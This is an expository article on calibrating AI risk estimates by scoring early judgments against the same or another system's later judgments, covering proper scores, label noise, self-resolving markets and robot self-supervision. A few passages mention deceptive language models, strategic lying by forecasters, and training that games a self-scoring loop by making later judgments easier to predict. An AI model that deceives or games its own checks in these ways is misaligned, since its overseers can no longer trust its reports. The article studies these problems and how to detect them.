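# Calibrating an AI System's Risk Estimates Against Its Own Later Judgments

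## What does it mean to score an earlier judgment against a later one?

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. When a calibrated weather service announces a 60% chance of rain, it rains on about 60% of those days. Checking calibration requires a record of the forecasts and a record of what followed, and meteorologists have long kept both. An AI system that has to judge danger on the spot usually has no record of what followed, because nobody goes back to note what each blurred shape at the roadside really was. But the system often gets a better look a few seconds or minutes later. Engineers can use its later estimate in place of the missing record, scoring the early estimate against it and using the scores to correct future early estimates.

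Suppose a car's camera picks up an upright shape 80 metres ahead, and the car's software gives it a 20% chance of being a pedestrian. At 15 metres, the same software is nearly certain whether it is one. The 20% is the earlier judgment, the near-certainty is the later judgment, and what the shape actually was is the outcome, whether or not anyone ever learns it. Much of the difference between the two judgments comes from how many pixels the shape covers. In *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection*, Kassem Sbeyti and Klein (2026) give the example of a car that covers 200 by 150 pixels (30,000 in total) at 10 metres from the camera, but 25 by 18 (450) at 80 metres. They also note that detection software gives distant objects systematically lower confidence even when the detection is correct. Comparing earlier judgments with later ones could expose this kind of regular error.

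### The loop

The system stores its estimate with the evidence it used, here the 20% and the image from 80 metres. It then finds its later judgment of the same object and scores the estimate against it. It uses the accumulated scores to adjust its future estimates in similar cases.

The earlier judgment has to be stored before the informative evidence comes in. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds this order into XConf, a method that corrects a language model's confidence using a file of its own past tasks. The model writes a short reflection on its answer and states its confidence before the answer is graded. After grading, it adds a lesson to the file. The method withholds that lesson when the model reflects on an answer that hasn't been graded yet, because knowing the result biases self-judgment in ways that instructions alone do not remove.

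Scoring an earlier estimate against a later one requires matching estimates of the same object, and this matching can fail. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. Fortune (2019) reported the US National Transportation Safety Board's findings that the car's radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, and that the software classified her as a vehicle and then changed the classification several times. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software treated her as a new object at each change and so lost her earlier track. A scoring system built on this software would probably have found no later estimate to compare with the first. Even with good tracking, the car and the pedestrian both move between estimates, so the two estimates describe different situations.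 Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, handle this with a function that converts the state of the world at one time into its state at another, so that the robot compares two estimates of the same thing.

A prediction's resolution is the moment when the later judgment gives it a label. The simplest adjustment is a correction table. If shapes that the software gives a 20% chance of being pedestrians turn out to be pedestrians 35% of the time, the table replaces 20% with 35%. XConf does something similar. It takes past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, finds the 50 most like the current one, and counts how many of those the model got right.

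### Calibration and proper scores

Let *p* be the stated probability and *y* the outcome, which is 1 if the shape was a pedestrian and 0 if it was not. Calibration means that among all cases with the same stated *p*, the share with *y* = 1 is *p*. The definition concerns groups because we can learn very little about calibration from a single case. If a shape given a 20% chance of being a pedestrian turns out to be one, it may have been one of the expected one in five. Gopalan and Hu (2025) make the general point in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that we see only outcomes, never the true probability. Two forecasters can give the same day a 60% and a 30% chance of rain and both be calibrated, because they group the days differently.

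A scoring rule turns each pair of *p* and *y* into a penalty. The Brier score is the squared difference (*p* − *y*)², averaged over cases. The logarithmic score charges −ln *p* when the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) when it does not. Both are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by stating its true probability. For the Brier score the reason fits on one line. If the event has probability *q*, the expected penalty for stating *p* is

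*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

and only the first term on the right depends on *p*. The plain difference |*p* − *y*| looks just as sensible and is not proper. With *q* at 35%, stating 35% costs 0.455 on average and stating 0% costs only 0.35, so a system trained on that score would learn to deny every pedestrian who is less likely than not.

Both scores are proper, but the Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty is infinite when a forecaster states 0% for something that then happens. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) leaves the logarithmic score out of its general results for this reason. When dangers are rare, however, the logarithmic score has the advantage of being more sensitive to underestimates. If a system states 0.1% for events that occur 1% of the time, its expected Brier score worsens by less than 1%, and its expected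 logarithmic score by about a quarter.

### A hundred shapes at 20%

Suppose the car's records hold 100 shapes that the software put at 20% from 80 metres away, and 35 of them turned out to be pedestrians. Each of the 35 costs 0.8² = 0.64 and each of the other 65 costs 0.2² = 0.04, which makes a Brier score of (22.4 + 2.6) / 100 = 0.25. Had the software said 35% every time, the score would have been 0.2275. The difference, 0.0225, is 0.15², the square of the gap between what the software said and what happened. (Saying 50% every time would also have scored 0.25, because 50% misses by the same 15 points.)

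Chance is a poor explanation for 35 pedestrians among 100 shapes. If the 20% estimate were right and the shapes were independent, the count would vary around 20 with a standard deviation of 4, so 35 is nearly four standard deviations too high. Seven pedestrians among 20 shapes would also be 35%, but that would be much weaker evidence. Video frames of the same pedestrian aren't independent, so 100 of them are closer to one case than to 100.

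So 0.0225 of the score is calibration error, and 0.2275 is uncertainty that remains after the correction. Foster and Hart give a short proof that the score always splits this way, and trace the result to Sanders, Murphy, and DeGroot and Fienberg. When forecasts are grouped by stated probability, the calibration part is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency. The other part, which they call refinement, is the average of *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the observed frequency in the group. Refinement is also the lowest Brier score any correction table could reach on the same record, because a table changes the numbers attached to the groups but leaves the groups as they are.

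To get below it, the software has to tell the shapes apart. Say 50 of the 100 stood near a crossing, and 30 of those were pedestrians, against 5 of the 50 elsewhere. A system that states 60% for the one lot and 10% for the other is exactly as well calibrated as a system that states 35% throughout, but its Brier score is 0.165. A three-part version of the split, which Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, credit to Murphy, gives this improvement a term of its own:

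Brier score = calibration error − informativeness + base-rate uncertainty,

or here 0 − 0.0625 + 0.2275. Much of the literature calls the middle term "resolution", an unlucky clash with the moment when a prediction gets its label.

The system that always states 35% is the standard example of a forecaster that is calibrated but useless. It is calibrated because 35% is the average rate. But it gives the car the same number for a lamp post as for a child, so any rule of the form "brake above a certain percentage" will make the car brake for everything or for nothing. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) shows that acting on a calibrated forecast as if it were the truth is the best policy among those that use only the forecast, but even the best such policy is of little use if the forecast never varies.

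### Expected calibration error

Many machine-learning papers report calibration on its own, as the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of predictions in its bin. For the 100 shapes at 20%, the ECE is 0.15.

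Binned calibration error is easy to read but can mislead. Suppose a bin from 20% to 30% holds equal numbers of forecasts at 22% and 28%, but the events forecast at 22% happen 28% of the time and those forecast at 28% happen 22% of the time. Every forecast is six points off, yet the bin shows no error because the forecasts and the frequencies both average 25%. Simeone calls the measure a biased and inconsistent estimator because its value depends on the number and width of the bins, and Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change which of two methods scores better.

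A worse problem is that ECE and similar measures don't reward informative predictions, so a method can get a good value by discarding information. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) examines a published example. Gupta and Ramdas had recommended recalibrating image classifiers by sorting each class's probabilities into bins and replacing them with observed frequencies, without rescaling the results to sum to one. This method beat all the others on their calibration measure. Resin split the Brier score into components for seven classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. With Brier scores multiplied by 100, the calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.009, but the Brier score itself rose from 0.781 to 1.832. The share of images misclassified rose from 4.9% to 11%. A smoother correction of the same raw predictions lowered both the calibration error and the Brier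 score, so the loss was avoidable. An ECE figure reported without a Brier score or similar measure is therefore suspect.

Foster and Hart study an adjustment step that replaces each forecast with the running average of past outcomes in its group. They show that in the long run, the adjusted forecasts' Brier score is no higher than the original forecaster's refinement, whatever the sequence of outcomes. This guarantee applies to the whole record, not to next week's forecasts. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) asks why predictions adjusted to fit past cases should still be calibrated on future ones. It adds that methods which only look back often settle on base rates, like the forecaster who says 35% to everything.

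### Where the label comes from

The resolver is whatever supplies the label. In the pedestrian example, it is the same system at a later time. Rabiee and Biswas use this kind of resolver for robots that refine an estimate as they move. They assume that the estimate of a past state improves as more observations come in, which is true only under certain conditions.

A different system with more information can also supply the judgment used for scoring. Rabiee and Biswas suggest a fleet in which most robots judge depth with a pair of cheap cameras and a few also carry lidar, a laser rangefinder whose measurements serve as labels for the cameras' estimates. The labels could also come from a slow program that reconstructs the scene overnight or a person who reviews the footage.

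A prediction can also be scored against the event itself, such as whether the robot got across the gravel or got stuck. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a language model agent in simulated environments to state, at each step, its confidence that the whole task would succeed, and scored each statement against the final success or failure. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Hathidara used the final outcome because many different actions can be reasonable at a given step, so there is often no clear answer to whether a step was correct, while the environment does report whether the agent solved the task.

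The meaning of a score depends on the resolver. If the count of 35 pedestrians comes from the car's own view at 15 metres, the 15-point gap is the difference between two judgments by the same system. If the software mistakes shop-window mannequins for people at both distances, the 35 includes them and the score does not reveal the mistake. A mistake present in both the earlier and the later judgment is called a shared error. A collision sensor does not share the camera's blind spots, but it registers only collisions, which are hopefully rare.

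### Probability of harm, and how bad the harm is

The arithmetic so far applies to any event, including rain. An estimate is a risk estimate when the event is a harm. The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The loop can test only the probability, so the calibration test is the same for a 1% chance of scraping a bin and a 1% chance of killing someone.

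The system takes severity into account when it chooses what to do. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 0.9, so it is better to carry one whenever the chance of rain is 10% or more. By the same reasoning, if failing to brake for a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the chance that a pedestrian is there is 1% or more. It would then brake whether the software's estimate was 20% or 35%, but with a threshold of 25% it would brake only at 35%. The 20% is only part of the risk, since the probability of harm also depends on how likely the car is to hit the pedestrian if it carries on.

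### Why engineers want it

Scoring a system's earlier judgments against its later ones mainly saves researchers from labelling data by hand. Rabiee and Biswas call hand labelling cumbersome and add that an error model trained on such labels is accurate only in the environments that someone has labelled. A robot that labels its own past estimates gathers examples in the lighting and on the surfaces where it works, and can continue when it moves to another site. Zhang and colleagues make a similar case for language models, where the record is a by-product of tasks that somebody was going to grade anyway. The supply of labels is still uneven, because some objects, such as a shape that turns into a side street 60 metres away, never get one.

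## When can a later judgment stand in for the truth?

A later judgment is usually another probability. Software that gave a shape a 20% chance of being a pedestrian from 80 metres away might give it 95% or 5% from 15 metres. The system can safely learn from the 95% if later judgments like it are right 95% of the time. If the later judgments are systematically wrong, the system learns the same error.

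### The favourable case

Let *p* be the true probability that a shape is a pedestrian, given all the data the software had at 80 metres, and let *q* be the software's later judgment. Suppose *q* is the true probability given that data and everything recorded since. Then the average of *q* over all the shapes that looked alike from 80 metres is *p*. This is the tower property of conditional probability. For example, suppose 300 shapes looked alike and 105 of them were pedestrians, so *p* is 35%. From 15 metres, the software gives 95% to 100 of them, of which 95 are pedestrians, and 5% to the other 200, of which 10 are. The two groups contain 105 pedestrians in total, so the average of *q* is also 35%.

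It follows that

average of (*r* − *q*)² = (*r* − *p*)² + variance of *q*.

The early statement affects only the first term, so the software scores best by stating *p*, just as it would against outcomes. The two scores differ by a fixed amount. Among shapes with the same *q*, a share *q* are pedestrians, so their average Brier penalty is (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Averaging over all the shapes gives

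Brier score against outcomes = score against later judgments + average of *q*(1 − *q*).

In the example the last term is 0.0475. Stating 20% scores 0.25 against outcomes and 0.2025 against later judgments, while stating 35% scores 0.2275 and 0.18. The difference between the two statements is 0.0225 either way, so forecasters scored on the same shapes keep the same ranking. But the scores against later judgments are too low, which makes the forecasts look better than they are, and the error is larger when the later judgments are uncertain. If the software learned nothing on the way and gave every shape 35% again at 15 metres, an early 35% would get a perfect score of zero. Comparing two cars, each scored against its own later judgments, is therefore a poor way to find the better forecaster.

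A later judgment can stand in for the true probability if it is right on average. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, prove that squared error against a stand-in is a strictly proper score exactly when the stand-in has this property. They tested the approach on 426 forecasters and 98 questions from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Their stand-in was the crowd's average forecast, pushed away from 50% (an average of 70% became about 84%). Scores against it predicted a forecaster's accuracy on other questions almost as well as scores against the real outcomes did.

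A good stand-in can work better than the outcome because it removes some luck. The variance of the penalty difference between stating 20% and stating 35% is proportional to the variance of whatever the software is scored against, which is 0.2275 for outcomes and 0.18 for the later judgments. With the later judgments, engineers would therefore need about a fifth fewer cases to see which statement is better. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) proves a general result of this kind for forecasts of financial volatility. Random error in the later judgments increases the number of cases needed. In simulations, *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (2021) found that comparisons stay valid with a noisy stand-in, but that real differences between forecasts become harder to detect.

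Whether a later judgment can stand in for the truth depends on the score. The logarithmic score works for the same reason as squared error, but the absolute difference |*r* − *q*| misleads here, just as it does when estimates are scored against outcomes. Volatility researchers faced the same problem because they can't observe volatility directly. *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies* (Patton, 2004) shows which error measures rank forecasts correctly even when volatility is measured imperfectly.

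The later judgment must also take into account the evidence behind the earlier one. Suppose hazards and harmless shapes are equally common, and each observation gives a clue that is right 80% of the time. After one clue pointing to a hazard, the right probability is 80%. A later judgment based on both clues will be either 94% or 50%, which average 80% when weighted by likelihood. But a later judgment based only on the second clue will be either 80% or 20%, with a weighted average of about 61%, so the system would learn to estimate 61% when the right probability is 80%. This error shrinks as the later evidence gets stronger. If the second clue is right 99% of the time, the average is 79%. The problem matters most when the resolver is a different system with different sensors, because it may have better information overall but lack some of the first system's evidence.

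### What a system learns from wrong labels

Many systems round the later judgment to a yes or no before using it as a label. This loses information even when the later probabilities are perfect. In the example, rounding 95% to yes and 5% to no gives 100 pedestrians among the 300 shapes, or 33% instead of 35%. It is therefore better to use the probabilities themselves as labels.

Real labels have larger errors. Let the miss rate *m* be the share of real hazards that the later label calls harmless, and the false-alarm rate *f* the share of harmless shapes that it calls hazards. If neither rate depends on how the shape looked earlier, a system trained with a proper score on these labels learns

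learned risk = (1 − *m*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*).

With *m* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.01, this gives:

| True risk | Learned risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 40.5% |

Whether a resolver's misses or its false alarms matter more depends on how rare hazards are. If a resolver misses one hazard in five and flags one harmless shape in a hundred, the misses matter more at a true risk of 10%, and the system learns to slightly underestimate the risk. At a true risk of 0.1%, the false alarms matter far more. Out of 100,000 such shapes, 100 are hazards, and the resolver flags 80 of them along with 999 harmless shapes, so the learned risk is about eleven times the true one. Because of the false alarms, the learned risk can never fall below 1%, and a car that brakes whenever the risk is 1% or more would brake for every shape on the road.

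If engineers know *m* and *f*, they can undo the damage:

*p* = (learned risk − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

The correction works well for moderate risks and badly for small ones. Suppose the engineers believe that *f* is 0.9% when it is really 1%. They would correct the learned 8.9% to 10.1%, which is close to the true risk, but they would estimate the true risk of 0.1% as 0.23%. If they believed *f* was 1.1%, their estimate of the smaller risk would be negative.

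Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, correct the score instead. Write *S*₁ for the penalty that a forecast would get if the hazard were real and *S*₀ for the penalty if it were not. When the label is yes, they charge

[(1 − *f*)*S*₁ − *mS*₀] / (1 − *m* − *f*),

and when it is no, they charge

[(1 − *m*)*S*₀ − *fS*₁] / (1 − *m* − *f*).

For a stated risk of 10%, the Brier penalty is 0.81 if the hazard is real and 0.01 if it isn't. The corrected penalties are about 1.01 for a yes label and very slightly below zero for a no label. If the hazard is real, the label is yes 80% of the time and the corrected penalty averages 0.81, the same as if the truth were known. The correction adds noise because it widens the gap between the two penalties by a factor of 1 / (1 − *m* − *f*). That factor is only 1.27 here, but it would be 20 with a miss rate of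 50% and a false-alarm rate of 45%. When the two rates add up to 1, the label carries no information about the hazard and no correction exists.

Someone still has to measure the error rates. *Replication Markets* (2020), which tested this kind of score on predictions about art prices, identifies measuring them as the remaining challenge. The obvious way is to have a better resolver, such as a person or a lidar, check a random sample of the later labels. With 100 real hazards in the sample, the estimate of a 20% miss rate would have a standard error of about four percentage points.

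### Shared error

The formulas above treat every hazard as equally likely to be missed. Suppose instead that the camera never detects thin wires at any distance, that wires make up 20 of every 100 hazards, and that the camera detects all the rest. The overall miss rate is still 0.2, but for wires it is 1. If there are no false alarms, every later label for a wire is "harmless", and the system learns that a scene with a wire across the road carries no risk. The correction divides each learned risk by 0.8, which leaves the risk for wires at zero and raises a correctly learned 10% elsewhere to 12.5%.

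This doesn't show up in the scores. An early estimate of 0% followed by a later judgment of 0% gets no penalty, so the wires count among the system's best predictions. In general, the system learns *p* plus the average error of the later judgment among cases that looked alike at the time of the early estimate. Large errors that cancel out within such a group only add noise, but even small errors bias the estimate if they all point the same way, and more data of the same kind won't remove that bias.

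Taking more looks may not expose an error that they all share. Liu and Chen have a method for estimating error rates without any outcomes. Several people label each case, and the method counts how often one randomly chosen person says yes, how often two both do, and how often three all do. Those frequencies determine the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of real yes cases, provided somebody knows whether yes cases are the majority. The derivation requires people's mistakes to be independent among cases with the same true answer. Three looks through the same camera violate that condition because they can share the same errors. If the three labels are always wrong together, all three frequencies are equal, and the equations give error rates of zero even though the labels may be badly wrong.

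A different system helps to the extent that it fails on different cases. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) had twelve language-model agents mark their own and each other's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across the twelve agents, self-given scores had a correlation of 0.54 with actual accuracy, against 0.90 for scores from peers. The sample is small, and the agents may have seen the questions in training. An agent marking its own answer also has no better evidence than when it answered, unlike a car at 15 metres, which has a much better image than it had earlier. Still, the result is what we would expect if agents tend to repeat their own mistakes when they mark themselves.

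### When the estimate is a distance

Robots often estimate a distance instead of a probability. Say the early estimate has a typical error (standard deviation) of 2 m and the later one 0.5 m. An engineer who never learns the real distance has only the difference between the two estimates, and would like to use its spread as a measure of the early error. The variance of the difference is

σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*ρ*σ₁σ₂,

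where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors.

If the errors are independent, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of 2.06 m, slightly more than the 2 m the engineer wants, because it includes the later estimate's own error. If both estimates are optimal, the standard deviation is 1.94 m. An optimal later estimate still gives the early reading some weight, here one sixteenth, so it contains a little of that reading's error. The two errors therefore have a correlation of 0.25, and the variance of the difference becomes σ₁² − σ₂². Either way, the engineer is off by about 3%, which hardly matters.

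With a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference drops to 1.57 m, and the engineer would think the early estimate's error is about a fifth smaller than it is. If the errors are bell-shaped, a range meant to contain the true distance 95% of the time would then contain it only about 88% of the time. Errors might be this strongly correlated if the same network estimates depth both times and misjudges the distance to the same glass wall. The problem is worse when the later estimate is no better than the early one: two estimates with errors of 2 m and a correlation of 0.9 typically differ by only 0.89 m. An error that is the same in every case doesn't affect the spread at all, and if a badly fitted lens makes both estimates 1 m too long, their difference doesn't change either.

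The engineer can't calculate *ρ* from the differences alone. A spread of 1.57 m could come from an early error of 2 m with a high correlation, or an early error of about 1.5 m with no correlation.

### Self-resolving prediction markets

Economists face the same problem with people's forecasts. Proper scoring rules began in meteorology, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) recounts that Brier was looking for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Economists now use such rules to pay people for revealing what they believe. But the rules need an answer to score against, and some questions never get one, or get one only after the forecasters have died. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes paying forecasters according to what a better-informed forecaster says later.

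Their market takes one trader at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, has some private information (a "signal"), and states a probability. After every report the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last report then takes the place of the outcome. A trader who moved the market's probability from *a* to *b* receives

*c* ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *c*) ln[(1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)],

where *c* is the closing report. This is the improvement in the logarithmic score, averaged as if the event had probability *c*. Somebody who moves the market from 50% to 70% gains 0.25 if it closes at 90% and loses 0.17 if it closes at 40%.

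The argument for treating the last trader's report as the truth relies on the tower property. A trader who reports honestly, and whose successors believe the report, expects the closing report to equal the trader's own probability on average. But because successors believe the report, a lie can also move the closing report, so honesty isn't always the best strategy. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which a trader's private signal leads to a probability of either 49% or 99%, and the next trader knows almost nothing. If the true figure is 49%, reporting it gives the first trader a penalty of 0.693 under a simple agreement score. Reporting 99% reduces the penalty to 0.055, because the next trader copies the 99% and the two agree almost perfectly.

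To limit traders' influence on their own scores, the market pays the last *k* traders a flat fee and scores everyone else against someone at least *k* steps later, whose view rests on many signals that the earlier trader could not influence. By the theorem, truthful reporting is a strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium when *k* is large enough. This means that a trader who expects the others to be honest expects a lower payoff from lying than from reporting truthfully. The required *k* depends mostly on how informative the signals are. By the paper's bound, if each trader has a yes-or-no signal that is right 80% of the time, 21 later signals keep a single report's effect on the trader's expectation of the closing report under one percentage point. If the signals are right 60% of the time, it takes 149.

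Random stopping keeps traders from knowing whether they are among the last *k*. A designer who wants about 50 scored traders and a *k* of 21 would close the market with probability 1/71 after each report, giving every trader a 74% chance of being scored.

The theorem assumes that traders are rational and care only about expected payment. They share a common prior, meaning they start with the same beliefs about how signals and outcomes are related. Each signal leads to a different belief, so later traders can infer a trader's signal from that trader's report. The signals are independent once the outcome is fixed, and none is too weak or too strong. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) raises concerns about the common prior, traders who have a stake in the outcome, and predictions that change the outcome. It also notes how much power the market gives to the last trader.

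### One system on both sides

A car that scores its early judgments against its own later ones is like a market in which the same trader returns with better information. This makes some of the assumptions easier to meet but the most important one harder.

The assumption of a common prior is almost automatically met when one system makes both judgments. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) calls the assumption unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using such schemes in practice, since people have different experiences and models have different training data. Software that judges a shape twice relies on the same training data both times. But the theorem also requires the signals and outcomes to follow the shared prior. If the software learned from its training data that people don't walk on motorways, it will underestimate the chance that the shape is a person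 both at 80 metres and at 15.

Strategic lying is also less of a worry if the later judgment comes from a fixed program, because a perception network isn't trying to maximize its total payment across two reports. It becomes a worry again if training adjusts the same network that makes the later judgment, because training can then reduce the gap between the earlier and later judgments by making the later ones easier to predict. Training each prediction on the next one raises a version of this problem. If the system is predicting whether the car will hit something, the car's own braking also changes the answer. *Carroll Mechanisms* raises this objection about predictions that affect outcomes.

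The analogy fails because the theorem relies on new, independent signals to make one trader's influence negligible, and the car's images are not independent. Two images of a shop-window mannequin come from the same camera in the same light and go through the same software. Twenty-one more frames may add very little, because whatever caused the software's mistake in the first frame is still there. Moving closer does bring new information about anything that was too small or too blurred to recognise. The car's second look is therefore a good resolver for mistakes caused by distance, but a bad one for mistakes caused by the software's assumptions about the world.

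A second system with its own sensors comes closer to the market's assumptions. Some evidence from people supports using a better-informed resolver. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews a trial by Karger and colleagues with 1,284 online participants. One group earned money by predicting the predictions of "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. This group was about as accurate as a group paid on the real outcomes, and more accurate than people who received no reward for accuracy. However, the superforecasters were scored against outcomes, so their reports were tied to the truth, unlike those in a closed loop of judgments.

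### Agreement without information

Schemes of this kind are known as peer prediction because they score people against their peers. The oldest objection to them is that people can agree without knowing anything. Lehmann gives the example of a game that pays two players for putting the same label on a picture. The game rewards guessing what most people would say, so a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", since the other player probably won't know the species.

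Srinivasan and colleagues concede that their market has an equilibrium in which everybody repeats the same number regardless of what they know. They make it unattractive by paying nothing to a trader who repeats the previous report, so only the first trader can earn anything in it. Their variant that scores each trader against the report made a fixed, even number of steps later has another equilibrium, in which traders alternate between 0% and 100% and all collect infinite payments. Scoring everyone against the single closing report is meant to avoid unlimited payouts.

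In an experiment by Gao and colleagues that Lehmann describes, online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds and soon settled on an equilibrium of untruthful reports that paid more than honest ones. Workers paid a flat fee told the truth more often. The experiment was close to a worst case for peer prediction, because the game made collusion easy and honesty took no effort.

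The evidence on self-resolving markets is limited. In *Self-resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij had traders guess the share of black balls in an urn, and found a self-resolving market and an ordinary one equally accurate. Lehmann points out that many participants failed the comprehension check and may not have understood how the two markets differed. In another experiment, with 78 people, the self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. Neither experiment used the exact payment rule that Srinivasan and colleagues later proposed.

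Results with language models are more hopeful. Qiu and colleagues score a model's answer by how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict what other models will answer. Retraining on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that a model with 8 billion parameters had lost in earlier training that made it deceptive, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. A model asked to judge answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Qiu and colleagues also prove that a large and diverse pool of models can replace the assumption of a common prior.

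This is good evidence that comparing models' answers can expose lying. It is weaker evidence about honest mistakes, because the theorems are about whether a model reports the answer it has, and models that share a misconception would all report it honestly. When a system checks itself, honest mistakes are a more likely problem than lying.

Agreement between reports cannot by itself establish the truth, however it is scored. Liu and Chen observe that if everyone swapped yes and no, the pattern of agreement would be exactly what honest reporters would produce in a world where the yes and no cases were swapped. Telling the two worlds apart requires outside information. In their setting one bit is enough, but only because they assume that reporters make independent mistakes. If errors are shared, someone has to check actual outcomes, on cases chosen without regard to the system's judgments. The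 checks can be few if they only need to keep reports honest, since Lehmann notes that honesty remains the best policy for a forecaster who has any chance of being scored against the truth. Measuring a blind spot takes more checks, because if one shape in a thousand is a hazard, a random sample of 1,000 shapes will contain only about one hazard.

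## How do robots and cars turn later observations into labels for earlier ones?

A robot can check some outcomes without human help, because it often drives to the place it has just judged. Suppose it has a long-range camera whose images are hard to interpret and a second sensor that gives a clear answer only up close. When the robot reaches a spot that its camera recorded earlier, the short-range sensor's reading becomes the label for the earlier image. Roboticists call this near-to-far learning.

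### From the near sensor to the far one

Nava, Guzzi and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Learning Long-Range Perception Using Self-Supervision from Short-Range Sensors and Odometry*, using a small wheeled robot with a webcam and five infrared proximity sensors, which detect obstacles within about 5 to 10 cm. They trained a neural network to predict, from a single image, whether each sensor would detect an obstacle if the robot drove straight ahead by 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 30 cm, for a total of 155 yes-or-no predictions per image.

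The labels come from a recording of the drive. At every moment the robot stores its image, its five sensor readings and its position, which it estimates from its movement (odometry). Afterwards, for each image, a program searches the recording for the moment when the robot was closest to the spot 10 cm ahead. If the robot came near enough, the sensor readings from that moment become the labels for that spot; otherwise the labels stay unknown. The program does the same for all 31 distances. Because errors in the estimated position build up as the robot moves, the program can limit the search to a short time window.

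Many labels stay unknown because the robot turned away before reaching the spot. During training, the program multiplies the network's error on these labels by zero, so they have no effect. Counting them as "no obstacle" would have been a mistake, since an obstacle is often why the robot never got there. To get more labels, the robot backed away 30 cm from each obstacle it met and returned, in five slightly different directions. Ninety minutes of driving in ten indoor and outdoor settings produced 50,000 labelled images.

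Nava and colleagues trained the network on eight settings and tested it on the other two. They measured the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random case with an obstacle than to a random case without one (the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was highest at short distances and fell as distance grew, reaching 0.5 beyond 28 cm. Obstacles beyond that distance were above the top edge of the picture, so more labels would not have helped.

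The network predicts a sensor reading, and the reading the sensor then measures becomes the label. If engineers take the prediction to mean "there is an obstacle here", the label is only as reliable as the sensor, whose range varies by a factor of two with the object's colour and size.

The idea grew out of off-road driving. Nava and colleagues describe work by Dahlkamp and colleagues (2006) on desert roads, in which a laser measured differences in height just in front of a car, and software used those measurements to learn what the road looked like in camera images. Hadsell and colleagues (2009) similarly used depth measured by a pair of cameras. In both cases the label and the image came from the same moment. Brooks and Iagnemma (2012), who worked on planetary rovers, instead paired an image of the ground ahead with the vibration measured when the vehicle later drove over it.

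### Replaying a recorded drive

Other cars may move before a self-driving car reaches them, so it has to match objects instead of places. *Exploiting Playbacks in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D Object Detection* (You, Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues, 2021) does this with recorded lidar data, which a car could process while parked overnight. The goal is to adapt a detector trained in one place to another, where it typically misses many distant cars.

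The detector first goes through the recording frame by frame. A tracker joins its detections into tracks, on the assumption that each car keeps roughly the same speed and heading. The program then works backwards through each track and corrects every position in the light of what came after:

smoothed position = first estimate + *C* × (smoothed next position − predicted next position).

Suppose the tracker predicted that a car would be 61 m away in the next frame, and the smoothed track puts it at 60 m. If *C* is 0.5, the program also moves its estimate of the car's position in the current frame half a metre closer. *C* is large when the current position was uncertain and the car's motion was easy to predict.

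The program also corrects the car's size by applying the average size from the three most confident detections to the whole track. Where the detector missed the car in the middle of a track, the program fills in the smoothed position. Finally, it extends the track at both ends by predicting where the car would have been and running the detector again on a small area around that point, with a much lower confidence threshold. It stops after three frames in a row without a match. This way, an approaching car that was first detected at 40 m can get a label at 70 m. You et al. then retrain the detector on the labels.

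They tested the method on five driving datasets, one from Germany (KITTI) and four from the United States. The table gives some results for cars 50 to 80 m away. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real cars with fewer false alarms. The middle column shows results for ordinary self-training, in which the detector learns from its own confident detections without tracking.

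| Trained on → adapted to | No retraining | Self-training | Playback labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse → KITTI | 18.0 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| nuScenes → Waymo | 24.9 | 42.5 | 50.1 |
| KITTI city and campus → KITTI residential and road | 36.2 | 35.9 | 41.4 |
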